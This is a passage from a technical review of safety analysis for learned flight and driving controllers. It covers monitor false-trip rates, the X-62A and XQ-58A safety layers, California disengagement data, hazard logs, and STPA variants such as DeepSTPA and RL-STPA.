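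The usual remedy is to require several violations in a row. The chance that three successive readings all fall outside the limit is 0.00135³, or about 2.5 in a billion, which gives one false trip in about 94 days of continuous operation. Waiting for two more readings delays the trip by 40 milliseconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 200 degrees per second turns another 8 degrees.

The delay is longer when the violation is slight. If the true angle is exactly at the limit, half of the readings fall outside it. The monitor then needs 2 readings on average to get one outside the limit, but 14 to get three in a row, which adds 240 milliseconds.

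The figure of 94 days also depends on the noise being independent from one reading to the next, but real sensor errors often persist. A gust, a vibration or a weak satellite signal can shift many readings in the same direction. If the error keeps the same value for a full second, for example, three readings in a row are hardly better than one, because all three contain the same error.

| Rule | Independent noise | Error that lasts one second |
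|---|---|---|
| One violation, 3 standard deviations inside | 15 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Three violations in a row, 3 standard deviations inside | 94 days | 12 minutes |
| One violation, 6 standard deviations inside | 235 days | 32 years |

Keeping further from the limit works in both cases, but it reduces the range in which the function may operate. Another option is to compare sensors of different types, whose errors are less likely to coincide. Engineers should measure how long the errors last before choosing, since a rule that looks excellent in theory may have almost no effect in practice.

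### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that Hobbs and colleagues considered for Have Leash, has one of the best-known monitors of this sort. The monitor checks more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when upgrading the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned controllers.

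Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, flew as a safety pilot in the programme that led to a dogfight between the AI-controlled jet and a human pilot in September 2023. Gray describes a trip as "disconcerting", because the flight still seems to be going wrong at first and improves only slowly. A pilot not expecting this might grab the controls too early, so the delay belongs in both training and the hazard list. Gray also says that all these tests counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

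Hobbs and colleagues classify the trips as a second, switching layer behind the Have Leash filter. In practice the layer behaves more like a latch, because the network stays off until the test engineer activates it again. The trips also limit the experiment to a narrower range of speeds and attitudes than the aircraft can survive, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

Monitoring 200 limits makes false trips more frequent. If the aircraft were three standard deviations inside every limit at once, with independent noise and the three-in-a-row rule, a false trip would occur about every 11 hours, compared with every 94 days for a single limit. The real rate should be lower because an aircraft is rarely close to many limits at the same time.

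A monitor with many limits can still leave some hazards uncovered. The trips keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, but Have Leash also needed a filter for separation from the lead aircraft and for the geofence.

### Violations that reveal an unlisted hazard

A recorded violation can have a cause that nobody thought of. When ISO (2022) revised ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, it added a clause on what the manufacturer should observe once customers are using a function, and how it should evaluate and resolve the issues it finds. Such observation can reveal triggering conditions that the analysis missed. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a car and brakes on the motorway.

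The first such event moves the road sign from the unknown hazardous scenarios to the known ones, which engineers can analyse, test and design against. A manufacturer cannot count the unknown scenarios that remain, but it can record how often new ones appear.

Waiting for a violation in each case would be slow. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, therefore calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, which engineers attach to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

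The landing function in the earlier flight-hour calculation, for example, meets its target of 10⁻⁷ only if it runs for less than six minutes per flight. Its average active time per flight is therefore a suitable indicator, with a threshold of six minutes. An airline could see the average rise over several months and act before the first failure.

For events that happen by chance, the threshold has to allow for luck. Suppose the manufacturer claims that a car leaves its lane without cause at most once in 10,000 km. If the claim were true, two such events in 10,000 km would still happen fairly often, so they are weak evidence against it. Five or more would have a chance of only about 0.4%, so after that many the manufacturer should stop relying on the claim.

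Governments also want some of these records. UN Regulation 185, for instance, relies partly on monitoring in service. California's new rules for autonomous vehicles require reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since July 2026, police officers there can also issue a notice when a vehicle seems to break a traffic law. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

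### Disengagements in California

For about a decade, California required companies that tested autonomous cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the test driver. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed the reports of 12 manufacturers from September 2014 to November 2016. The cars drove 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The study gives the fleet as 144 cars, but that figure is the sum of two yearly totals and probably counts many cars twice.

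Banerjee and colleagues used STPA in the opposite direction from most analysts, working from recorded events to loss scenarios, the method's fourth step. They drew a control structure for a typical autonomous car from technical documents. A program then searched each event report for key phrases, such as "didn't see the lead vehicle", and assigned the report to a cause that the team could place in the structure.

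Their best-known result is that machine learning caused 64% of all disengagements, made up of about 44% from perception and 20% from planning and control. Most of the rest came from ordinary hardware and software problems, such as a frozen program.

The 64% seems to cover only 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements. The published breakdown by cause leaves out Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, and the team ignored Tesla's figures because nearly all of its causes were unknown. Weighting the other four manufacturers' percentages by their number of disengagements gives 921 disengagements attributed to machine learning, which is 64% of 1,431 but only 17% of 5,328.

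| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Share due to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 572 | 88% |
| Nissan | 135 | 86% |
| Waymo | 464 | 64% |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 3% |

The range from 3% to 88% probably reflects how companies wrote their reports as well as how their cars worked. The team also assigned roadworks, sun glare and reckless drivers to perception because the car has to interpret them. This is defensible, but another team could have put reckless drivers in a separate category. As *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes, California set no categories for causes, so each study made its own.

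Even so, the reports are useful for a hazard list. An analyst who had covered only broken hardware and frozen software would learn from them that perception needs at least as much attention, and the exact percentage matters little for that purpose.

### Do disengagement counts measure safety?

Disengagement counts depend on company practice, which is the main objection to using them to compare cars, as journalists and companies often did. Mercedes-Benz reported one disengagement every 1.8 miles and Waymo one every 2,285 miles. Waymo's cars may well have been better, but the companies also tested on different roads and decided for themselves which events to report. Bosch and GM Cruise labelled all their disengagements, 44% of the total, as planned tests. The quality of the entries also varied. Volkswagen reported one driver reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues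 suspect is a mistake.

Disengagement rates also depend on the drivers' instructions and habits. A company that tells its drivers to take over in every doubtful situation will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest rate of any manufacturer fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but notes that such a rate can also fall because drivers come to trust the car, with no change to the system. In that case, a lower rate could mean that testing has become more dangerous.

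Waymo has tried to keep the driver's caution from affecting the count. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers more than 6.1 million miles, the company simulated what would have happened after each disengagement if the driver had not taken over, and counted only the cases that would have ended in contact with something. This is a much better measure, but it relies on a simulation of how other road users would have behaved, which outsiders cannot easily check.

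California has now dropped the reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only when the driver is responding to a system failure, which the department defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this measure because it feared having to report many routine takeovers.

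The department describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary ones. Waymo wrote in 2020 that California's definition covered only certain safety-relevant cases. If the regulator and the largest tester understood the rule differently, comparisons between companies could not be reliable.

The department was right to stop publishing a number that people misread, but the change also removes a way to find unlisted hazards. Suppose a test driver takes over because the car is steering towards a puddle that its network has classified as clear road. Nothing has broken, so it is unclear whether this counts as a malfunction or degradation. A good safety team will still keep the record for its own analysis, but the regulator may not see it.

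### Keeping the hazard log up to date

These results belong in the hazard log, the record the team maintains of known hazards, their causes and what it has done about each. For a function with monitors, each entry should also name the limit that guards against the hazard, the assumptions behind the limit and the person responsible for it. After a trip or takeover, that person can look up what the team expected in its analysis and compare it with the recording.

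| What the recording shows | What to change in the log |
|---|---|
| A real violation with a listed cause | Update how often the cause occurs, and check whether the safety case still holds |
| A real violation with an unlisted cause | Add the cause, and look for other hazards that it could lead to |
| A trip without a violation | Add it to the monitor's own entries, and check the assumed noise |
| A violation without a trip | Find out whether the sensor, the limit or the delay was at fault |
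| A takeover although no limit was passed | Ask the person why, and consider whether a limit or a hazard is missing |

The fourth row needs evidence from outside the monitor. In the fatal Ford crash in Philadelphia, for example, the driver monitor's data for the last five seconds contained no violation, and investigators found the problem in a camera image. A team that reviews only the recordings saved when a monitor trips will never find such cases, so it should also review a random sample of ordinary driving.

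The fifth row depends on people's willingness to report. Test pilots and safety drivers often notice odd behaviour before any monitored value reaches its limit, and a short note on why they took over may be more useful than the sensor data. If managers use the number of takeovers to judge the drivers or the product, people will report fewer takeovers.

A team may close an entry in the hazard list after a test shows that the function handles the situation, but the result applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Retraining on new images to fix one error can bring back another. The team should therefore record the version with each result and repeat the tests for closed entries before releasing a new version.

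## Can a learned component be treated as a box that may output anything?

Retraining would matter much less to a hazard analysis that made no claims about the network. Some analysts therefore draw the network as a single box in the control structure, assume it may give any command at any time while it is active, and ask whether everything around it would still keep the system safe.

With this any-output assumption, the analyst no longer asks why a network would give an unsafe command and assumes that it will. The rest of STPA stays the same. Bowers and Thomas illustrate the ordinary procedure, which includes that question, with an autonomous aircraft that breaks off a landing when it is too low on fuel to do so safely. A rule in its software makes it abandon a landing if the crosswind is too strong, but it has no wind measurement from the ground and judges the crosswind from its own sideslip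 higher up. An analyst can find this scenario by reading the rule.

The analyst still has to explain everyone else's mistakes. In the same example, the remote operator gets a good wind report from the ground and expects the aircraft to land without an order, so the operator does not give one.

Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, argues that standard STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning, which is an end-to-end process with no obvious control structure to draw. Treating the learned component as a box that may output anything avoids this difficulty, because the analyst doesn't have to draw a control structure inside the box.

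### The XQ-58A analysis

The fullest published example concerns the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a large uncrewed jet. Reinforcement-learning agents first flew it on 25 July 2023, on a three-hour sortie in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The agents had already practised in simulation for millions of hours and on ten X-62 sorties. A photograph published by Edwards Air Force Base shows a crewed F-15E in formation with the jet, so a mistake could have endangered people.

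An agent received the state of the aircraft, its safety limits and information about other objects. It commanded roll rate, throttle and load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of g). Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before anyone combined them.

Bowers, a flight tester, and Thomas, of MIT, applied STPA in three sessions:

- four days of training and analysis, covering only the aircraft
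- five days of training and analysis, covering the aircraft and the AI
- two days of analysis, with more detail on the AI

The analysis covered test operations but not the system's internal design. In their slides, the analysts describe the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and ask whether the three-layer "safety sandbox" around it can handle every situation.

| Layer | Protection |
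|---|---|
| Aircraft mechanisms | An automatic switch-off disables the agent when speed or altitude passes a limit. Command limiters clip each command to a minimum and a maximum |
| Agent mechanisms | Developers trained the agent in simulation to stay within the limits. It also disables itself if it exceeds them |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and the team does so if the aircraft passes an abort limit. A briefing covers unsafe behaviour to expect |

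An analyst who takes literally the assumption that a learned component may output anything cannot count its training as a safeguard. The agent's own switch-off function counts as one only if it is separate code that the network cannot influence.

The control structure includes four people. A test conductor orders the start of each test point and any abort. A chase pilot reports weather and nearby aircraft by radio. A remote pilot flies the aircraft and turns "autonomy mode" on and off, and an autonomy operator handles the agent's tasks. Below them are the agent and the aircraft's flight computer, which contains the limiters, the automatic switch-off and a scripted transition manoeuvre. The manoeuvre levels the aircraft, holds its current speed and gives control to the remote pilot.

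The diagram includes the activation steps, which the Have Leash diagram left out. The remote pilot enables autonomy mode, the agent requests control, and the flight computer consents.

### Commands that are safe one at a time

The first finding was that the limiters would not stop unsafe combinations of commands. If they allow roll rates up to 30 degrees per second and load factors up to 4 g, an agent can roll the aircraft upside down and then pull 3 g without exceeding either limit. The pull then acts in the same direction as gravity, so an aircraft flying at 150 m/s loses about 75 metres in two seconds, by which time it is sinking at about 75 m/s.

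The limiters also took no account of earlier commands, so they could not stop a growing oscillation. In this illustration, the agent never commands more than 20 degrees per second:

| Roll command | Duration | Bank angle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20°/s to the right | 1 s | 20° right |
| 20°/s to the left | 3 s | 40° left |
| 20°/s to the right | 5 s | 60° right |
| 20°/s to the left | 7 s | 80° left |
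| 20°/s to the right | 9 s | 100° right |

Each command is two-thirds of the limit, yet after 25 seconds the aircraft has rolled past the vertical. Limiting how fast the command may change would hardly help, because the command reverses only four times. A limit on the bank angle would stop the angle from growing but still let the aircraft swing from side to side.

Real controllers can oscillate when they respond to a situation that has already changed. If the aircraft responds more slowly than the simulator did, the agent keeps correcting for too long and overshoots. NASA had a related problem between 2006 and 2008, when it flew a controller with a neural network that adapted in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that, with control surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional pilot-induced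 roll oscillations.

Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as a whole, which is what run time assurance is meant to do. Control theory offers another remedy that comes with a proof. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) treats the network's output as an arbitrary signal up to a fixed size and adds a conventional feedback controller strong enough to counteract it. In the simplest case, if the network can push with 3 units of force and disturbances with 1, the feedback controller needs more than 4. The aircraft must therefore reserve most of its control power, which restricts what the network can do. The work so far has been in simulation, with simplified actuators.

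### A switch-off that nobody could safely test

The second finding was that the team could test the automatic switch-off only by flying at its real altitude and airspeed limits, because those limits were hard to change.

If the altitude floor is fixed at 1,000 metres, the crew must descend to 1,000 metres to check the switch-off, and if it fails, the aircraft is already at the limit. If the floor were adjustable, they could set it to 4,000 metres and fly through it with 3,000 metres to spare. The fixed limits also made it hard to enforce the envelope the reviewers had cleared for these flights, so the aircraft needed a new protection mechanism, according to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*.

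Later projects have made such tests easier. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School used the X-62 to test rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a system that puts a language model in command of small drones. With one drone in the air, the developers requested a target 30 metres outside its fence, and the software rejected it. They also had the safety pilot cut the motors by radio to check that the emergency stop worked without the rest of the system.

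An adjustable limit creates a new unsafe control action, because someone can set it to the wrong value or forget to restore it after a test. The crew should confirm the current limits before each activation.

### Who is flying?

The third finding was that the agent was not always in control when "autonomy mode" was on. For example, the mode could be on before the agent had requested control, while something else was still flying the aircraft. The remote pilot could see whether the mode was on, but had no direct indication of what the agent was doing.

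As with the status display in Have Leash, the pilot could be wrong about who was flying, even if every command from the network were perfect. The abstract calls such scenarios potentially catastrophic. The control structure contains a yes-or-no signal for whether the agent is in control, but it appears to go to the autonomy operator, so the remote pilot would depend on hearing this from a colleague. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous display for the pilot.

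The fourth finding is that the transition manoeuvre introduced new risks. The abstract does not list them, but levelling the wings, for example, could point the aircraft at the chase plane, and holding the current speed would be risky just above stall speed.

Bowers and Thomas judged the three layers "effective but imperfect". They applied STPA only after the ordinary airworthiness and safety reviews, when the design was already settled, so some problems were handled with workarounds. Extra test procedures could cover the gaps, but Bowers and Thomas considered these heavy-handed. They recommended doing STPA during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

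McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, faced the same constraint with a remotely piloted scale model of an airliner. They limited the analysis to commands their team could influence, and dropped unsafe control actions that depended on another one happening first. An analyst who assumes that the learned component may output anything cannot drop those actions. For example, a pilot who disables the agent too late causes harm only if the agent has already done something wrong, and the analyst is assuming that it has.

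### Where the assumption works well

The assumption that a learned component may output anything suits a test range, where the airspace is nearly empty, the aircraft flies high and a pilot is ready to take over. The low-risk flights of the X-62 are an example. Bill Gray told The Air Current that the aircraft's agents were "completely unproven robots".

The any-output assumption also lets a team change agents without repeating the analysis. In the Have Remy flights of autumn 2025, according to Aerospace America, crews tried at least five agents in about half a dozen flights, loading each from a tablet. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Few analysts would have predicted that manoeuvre, but under the any-output assumption they don't have to, provided that the limits on load factor protect the crew.

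This approach suits a small satellite even better. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that turns the InnoCube satellite with three spinning wheels. The team's failure analysis identified rotation above 20 degrees per second as a main danger, because it strains the antennas and weakens communication and solar power. The team capped the speed of the wheels and added an independent monitor that switches the controller off if the satellite turns faster than that. The satellite then idles until an operator resets it. Idling is safe because the solar panels supply enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

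Turning the wheels off is riskier, because a wheel that stops passes its spin to the satellite. The speed cap helps here too by limiting how much spin a wheel can store.

The cap also makes it possible to calculate the worst case. A wheel that goes from rest to its highest permitted speed turns the satellite at a rate equal to the wheel's inertia times its speed, divided by the satellite's inertia. The paper's figures give about 12 degrees per second on two axes and 24 on the third, so the third axis still needs the monitor. Under the stricter cap on the first flight, the rate on that axis was only about 17.

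That first flight, on 30 October 2025, used a network trained without any limit on rotation. It pointed the satellite to within one degree of the target in 114 seconds. The team later retrained the network with penalties for fast rotation and for abrupt changes in its commands, which should make switch-offs rarer.

### Where it breaks down

Treating a learned component as a box that may output anything requires a safe default action that the system can always take instead of following the network. The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, for example, needs a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight.

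In dense traffic, there may be no such manoeuvre. Suppose a car is one metre from the car beside it and the network steers towards that car with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². A monitor that can steer back equally hard must act within about 0.6 seconds, when the gap has halved, because stopping the sideways movement uses up the other half. If another car is close on the other side, the correction must also end at the right moment. Engineers could limit the steering so tightly that no command is dangerous, but then the car could not swerve around a fallen load.

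The assumption also means that the protection alone must meet the safety target. If the target for a catastrophic outcome is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the network may err at any moment, the protection can fail at most once in a billion hours. If developers could show that the network errs dangerously only once in 1,000 hours, and that the two fail independently, the protection could miss one dangerous error in a million and still meet the target.

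Testing can only partly support the claim that an aircraft stays safe whatever its learned component outputs. If the component issues three commands each second, each with ten possible values, it can produce 10³⁰ different sequences in ten seconds. Random commands in a simulator will cover almost none of them, so engineers need an argument about every state the aircraft could reach. Assuming that the component may output anything also cannot show that the function is useful, because such a component could fail every mission.

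Treating a network as a box that may output anything is least effective when its monitor depends on the same learned perception. Suppose a filter must keep an aircraft 150 metres from another, and both the agent and the filter use a learned tracker that places the other aircraft 200 metres too far away. The filter would let the agent fly into it. To be consistent, the analyst would have to assume that the tracker may output anything too, and the filter then could not guarantee any separation. The filter needs an independent measurement, such as a position that the other aircraft transmits. Pedestrians don't transmit their positions, so a car needs a different kind of independent sensor.

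The question has become more pressing for fighters. In 2026, X-62 agents flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor to approach a real T-38 jet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The aircraft's AI locked on to the target, which people had done in the 2024 dogfight tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Neither account explains how the aircraft's safety system measured its distance from the T-38.

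### Safety analysis in later flights

Most accounts of learned agents in flight since 2025 mention a way to end the agent's control but do not list hazards. In July 2026 an agent flew a standard F-16 with added equipment, and DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, mentions a switch that lets the pilot choose between human and AI control. Crews had checked the modified aircraft in flight the month before, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E fighter. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, from November 2026, says only that safety was part of development from the outset.

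Apart from Djebko and colleagues' report, the most detailed recent one is *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns a satellite. The team tested a network that chooses where a small satellite should point. Before trying it in orbit, they ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with further flight hardware. The processor tests showed that commands came too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, a fault that a limiter checking each command separately would have missed. The team also included a safety filter in the design but left the filter's results for a later paper.

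## What do the methods miss inside a learned component, and how have they been adapted?

Assuming that a learned component may output anything does not help when no safe default action exists, as in dense traffic. The analyst then has to ask how and why the component goes wrong. The older methods were poorly suited to that question because they are built for parts that either work or fail and decisions that follow a written rule. Since about 2020, several groups have adapted them.

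### Errors of degree and context

A brake pipe bursts or it holds. A network that estimates the distance to a lane marking is nearly always slightly wrong, and whether the error matters depends on the road. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, compare the size of an error with three limits:

- the bounds on accuracy, within which an output counts as accurate
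- the requirement, beyond which an output counts as failed
- the safety threshold, beyond which an output can put the whole system into a hazardous state.

An output can count as accurate and still cross the safety threshold. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has 0.975 metres to spare on each side. In a 2.5-metre lane at roadworks, it has 0.35 metres. Suppose the car normally wanders by 0.2 metres and the developer has set the accuracy bound for estimates of its position in the lane at 0.25 metres. An additional error of 0.2 metres in the estimate is within that bound in both lanes. It is harmless in the wide lane but takes the car over the line in the narrow one.

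Smith and colleagues define four "hazard contribution modes", which are ways a learned component's output can lead to a hazard. In the "expected" mode, the component performs as it did when its developers validated it.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | The network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that no longer applies, and the car follows it out of its lane |
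| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the marking seem farther away than it is, and the car steers across it |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone meets an aircraft head-on and banks left, an action that earned high rewards in training, but the rules of the air require both to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | The network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

An analysis that looks only for failures would miss the two accurate modes, because the network does what its developers trained it to do.

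The line between "expected" and "unexpected" is less clear. Smith and colleagues blame the lane-marking error on training data without temporary or removed markings, so another team could reasonably call it unexpected. The label affects the remedy. For expected modes, they recommend mainly prevention, such as adding the missing conditions to the data or penalising unsafe outputs during training. Unexpected modes also need monitors and backups during operation. A team unsure which label applies should plan for prevention as well as monitors and backups.

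They don't show how to derive the component's safety threshold from the vehicle's, which is probably the hardest part. In the lane example this takes one subtraction, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure how wrong a network is when it sorts camera images into pedestrians and street furniture.

### The York method for perception

Researchers at the University of York start from the information a vehicle needs and ask how that information could be wrong. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) defines a "hazardous internal system state" as one in which the vehicle's model of the world, or of its own condition, differs significantly from reality. The decision-making software has nothing else to check the model against, so it can choose correctly for the modelled situation and still cause a crash.

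The method adapts the hazard and operability study and its prompts, or guidewords. The team first describes a scenario, including the type of road, the weather and the goal. It then applies ten guidewords to each piece of information, such as the curvature of the lane, and records the resulting hazard, its consequences and its causes. Four of the guidewords show how the method works:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
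|---|---|---|
| More | Finds more elements than are relevant | A system for taxiing aircraft took joins in the concrete for painted centre lines |
| Other than | Puts an object in the wrong class | A Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Late | Identifies an object too late to respond safely | An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, identified a pedestrian as such 1.2 seconds before it hit and killed her |
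| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | The same car repeatedly reclassified the same pedestrian |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the standard list. In the Tempe crash, the software discarded the object's past movement each time it changed the object's class. If software needs one second of movement to predict a person's path but changes the class every 0.8 seconds, it will never predict that the person is about to cross. It could still detect something in every image and get a perfect score on a test that counts only detections.

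For lane centering, one entry covers underestimating how sharp a bend is. If the true radius is 250 metres and the network estimates 400, a car that sets its speed for a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² will take the bend at about 125 km/h (v = √(3 × 400) ≈ 35 m/s). Its actual sideways acceleration will be 4.8 m/s².

Molloy and McDermid note that the effect of an error can change with the operating mode. For example, misjudging the speed of the car ahead has different consequences when pulling away from a standstill than when holding a steady speed. They want the tables to include a column for the mode. For a switchable function, that column should probably cover stand-by and handing back control as well as the active state.

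The method is better at finding which errors matter than at explaining them. Almost every row lists the same few causes, such as "incorrect interpretation of camera data", so the tables give a developer little idea of what to change in the network. Analysts also fill in the tables by hand and make mistakes. The emergency braking table lists braking "too early" as the effect of perceiving a vehicle ahead as farther away than it is, but the car would actually brake late. The adaptive cruise control table lists the correct effect for the same error.

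### Causes in data and training

To find out why a network misreads a bend, an analyst has to look at how people trained it. The Have Leash analysis listed training as a possible cause but left the people responsible for it out of the control diagram. Leaving them out was normal practice, according to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a survey by Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023). Their keyword search returned 144 papers, of which 31 applied STPA to systems with learned components.

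Only two of the 31 surveyed studies modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component. More than half modified STPA or combined it with another method, but mostly to add topics such as security or tools such as fault trees. The survey ends in early 2023, so it omits the more recent methods described below.

Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which treats each stage of development (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment) as a control loop. The developer is the controller, training is the controlled process, and test results are the feedback. In reinforcement learning, the developer prepares a simulated environment and a reward instead of a data set.

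One case study is of an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. For each possible action, its network estimates a value, the total reward the car can expect afterwards, and the car takes the action with the highest value. The unsafe control actions include some by the developer, such as designing an incomplete reward or choosing a wrong training setting. For example, if the reward penalises only collisions, unnecessary braking is not penalised. The system may then learn to brake for shadows, and the car behind may hit the braking car.

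Modelling the developer as a controller is useful mainly because it makes the analyst ask what feedback the developer receives. A developer who sees only the average reward per run may not notice that the network crashes once in 10,000 runs. The constraint would be that someone reviews every crash in simulation as well as the average reward.

DeepSTPA also examines the network layer by layer, but this part is less convincing. One of its unsafe control actions is a gap between the estimated value of an action and its true value. Every trained network has such gaps, and they matter only if they change the choice of action. If braking is worth −2 and not braking −5, an error of 1 in either value does not change the choice, but overestimating the value of not braking by 4 means the car does not brake. Most developers would use the proposed remedies anyway, such as more varied training data and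 replaying past experience during training.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. They rate STPA as finding hazards "partially" at low cost and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively" at high cost. They developed DeepSTPA and assigned these ratings themselves, and their STPA baseline came from another team's analysis of a basic braking system. They do not report how many hours either method took or whether the additional findings led to a safer network. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) takes a similar approach with guidewords, which analysts apply to the system, the development stages and the inside of the network.

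### Policies with no stated sub-tasks

Conventional flight software usually has separate modules for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and an analyst can examine each one. A network trained by reinforcement learning goes directly from sensor readings to motor commands. The result of the training is called a policy. It maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each time step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

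Because the policy maximises an average, it can choose actions that carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose flying close to the trees earns a drone two extra points per flight, but once in 100 flights it causes a crash, with a penalty of 100 points. The risky route then scores one point more per flight on average, so training will favour it.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace the control diagram of such a system with a breakdown of its mission. Their procedure has seven steps:

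1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Divide the mission into sub-tasks, mainly by phase. Expert judgement and similar patterns of activity in the network can also guide the division.
3. Train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on each sub-task separately.
4. List the unsafe control actions for each sub-task. "Obstacle avoidance" counts as one control action here, although the policy has no command with that name.
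5. Repeat the tests with disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed responses, and look for patterns in the failures.
6. Turn the results into operating limits and changes to the training.
7. Retrain the policy and return to the second step until the results are good enough.

The second step differs most from ordinary STPA. The fifth also differs, because the analyst finds loss scenarios by experiment instead of by reasoning about the control structure.

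In the case study, a small simulated drone delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and below 15 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone must get past a tree.

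| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Ninety percent of flights succeeded with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Most failures came from avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training.

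That conclusion is too favourable. The drone seems to have flown 20 times at each wind speed, so 95% means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.1% to 25%. The drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree even in still air, the easiest test. The analysis lists this as a hazard, so by STPA's definition the policy violated a safety constraint, but a flight still counts as a success if the drone gets past the tree.

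Dividing a mission into sub-tasks also creates transitions that the sub-task tests don't cover. Each avoidance test starts at a fixed distance from the tree, but on a real flight the drone would arrive at whatever speed and angle the navigation phase produced. A policy could pass all three sub-tasks and still fail between two of them, much as a car can be safe while either the function or the driver is driving but unsafe during the handover. Tests should therefore start from states recorded in complete missions.

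Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind, each 3 million steps long, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They have not yet published results from this retraining, so the case study does not show that the loop improves a policy. They also acknowledge that the method finds correlations between conditions and failures, not the reasons for the network's decisions, and that it may miss rare cases.

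### End-to-end driving models

In older automated cars, a perception module passes a list of objects to a planning module, and engineers can inspect the list. An end-to-end model learns the whole path from the sensors to the driving commands. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into monolithic and modular ones. A monolithic model is a single network with nothing to inspect between input and output. A modular model keeps separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, with explicit interfaces, but developers train the parts together.

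UniSTPA covers only modular models. If a car's perception and planning have no visible interface between them, an analyst still has to treat the model as a single component.

Even in a modular model, an interface may be misleading. If the perception part learns to report distances 10% too short, the planning part can learn to compensate during joint training. The car then drives well even though the distances at the interface are wrong, and an engineer who corrected only the perception part would make the car brake late.

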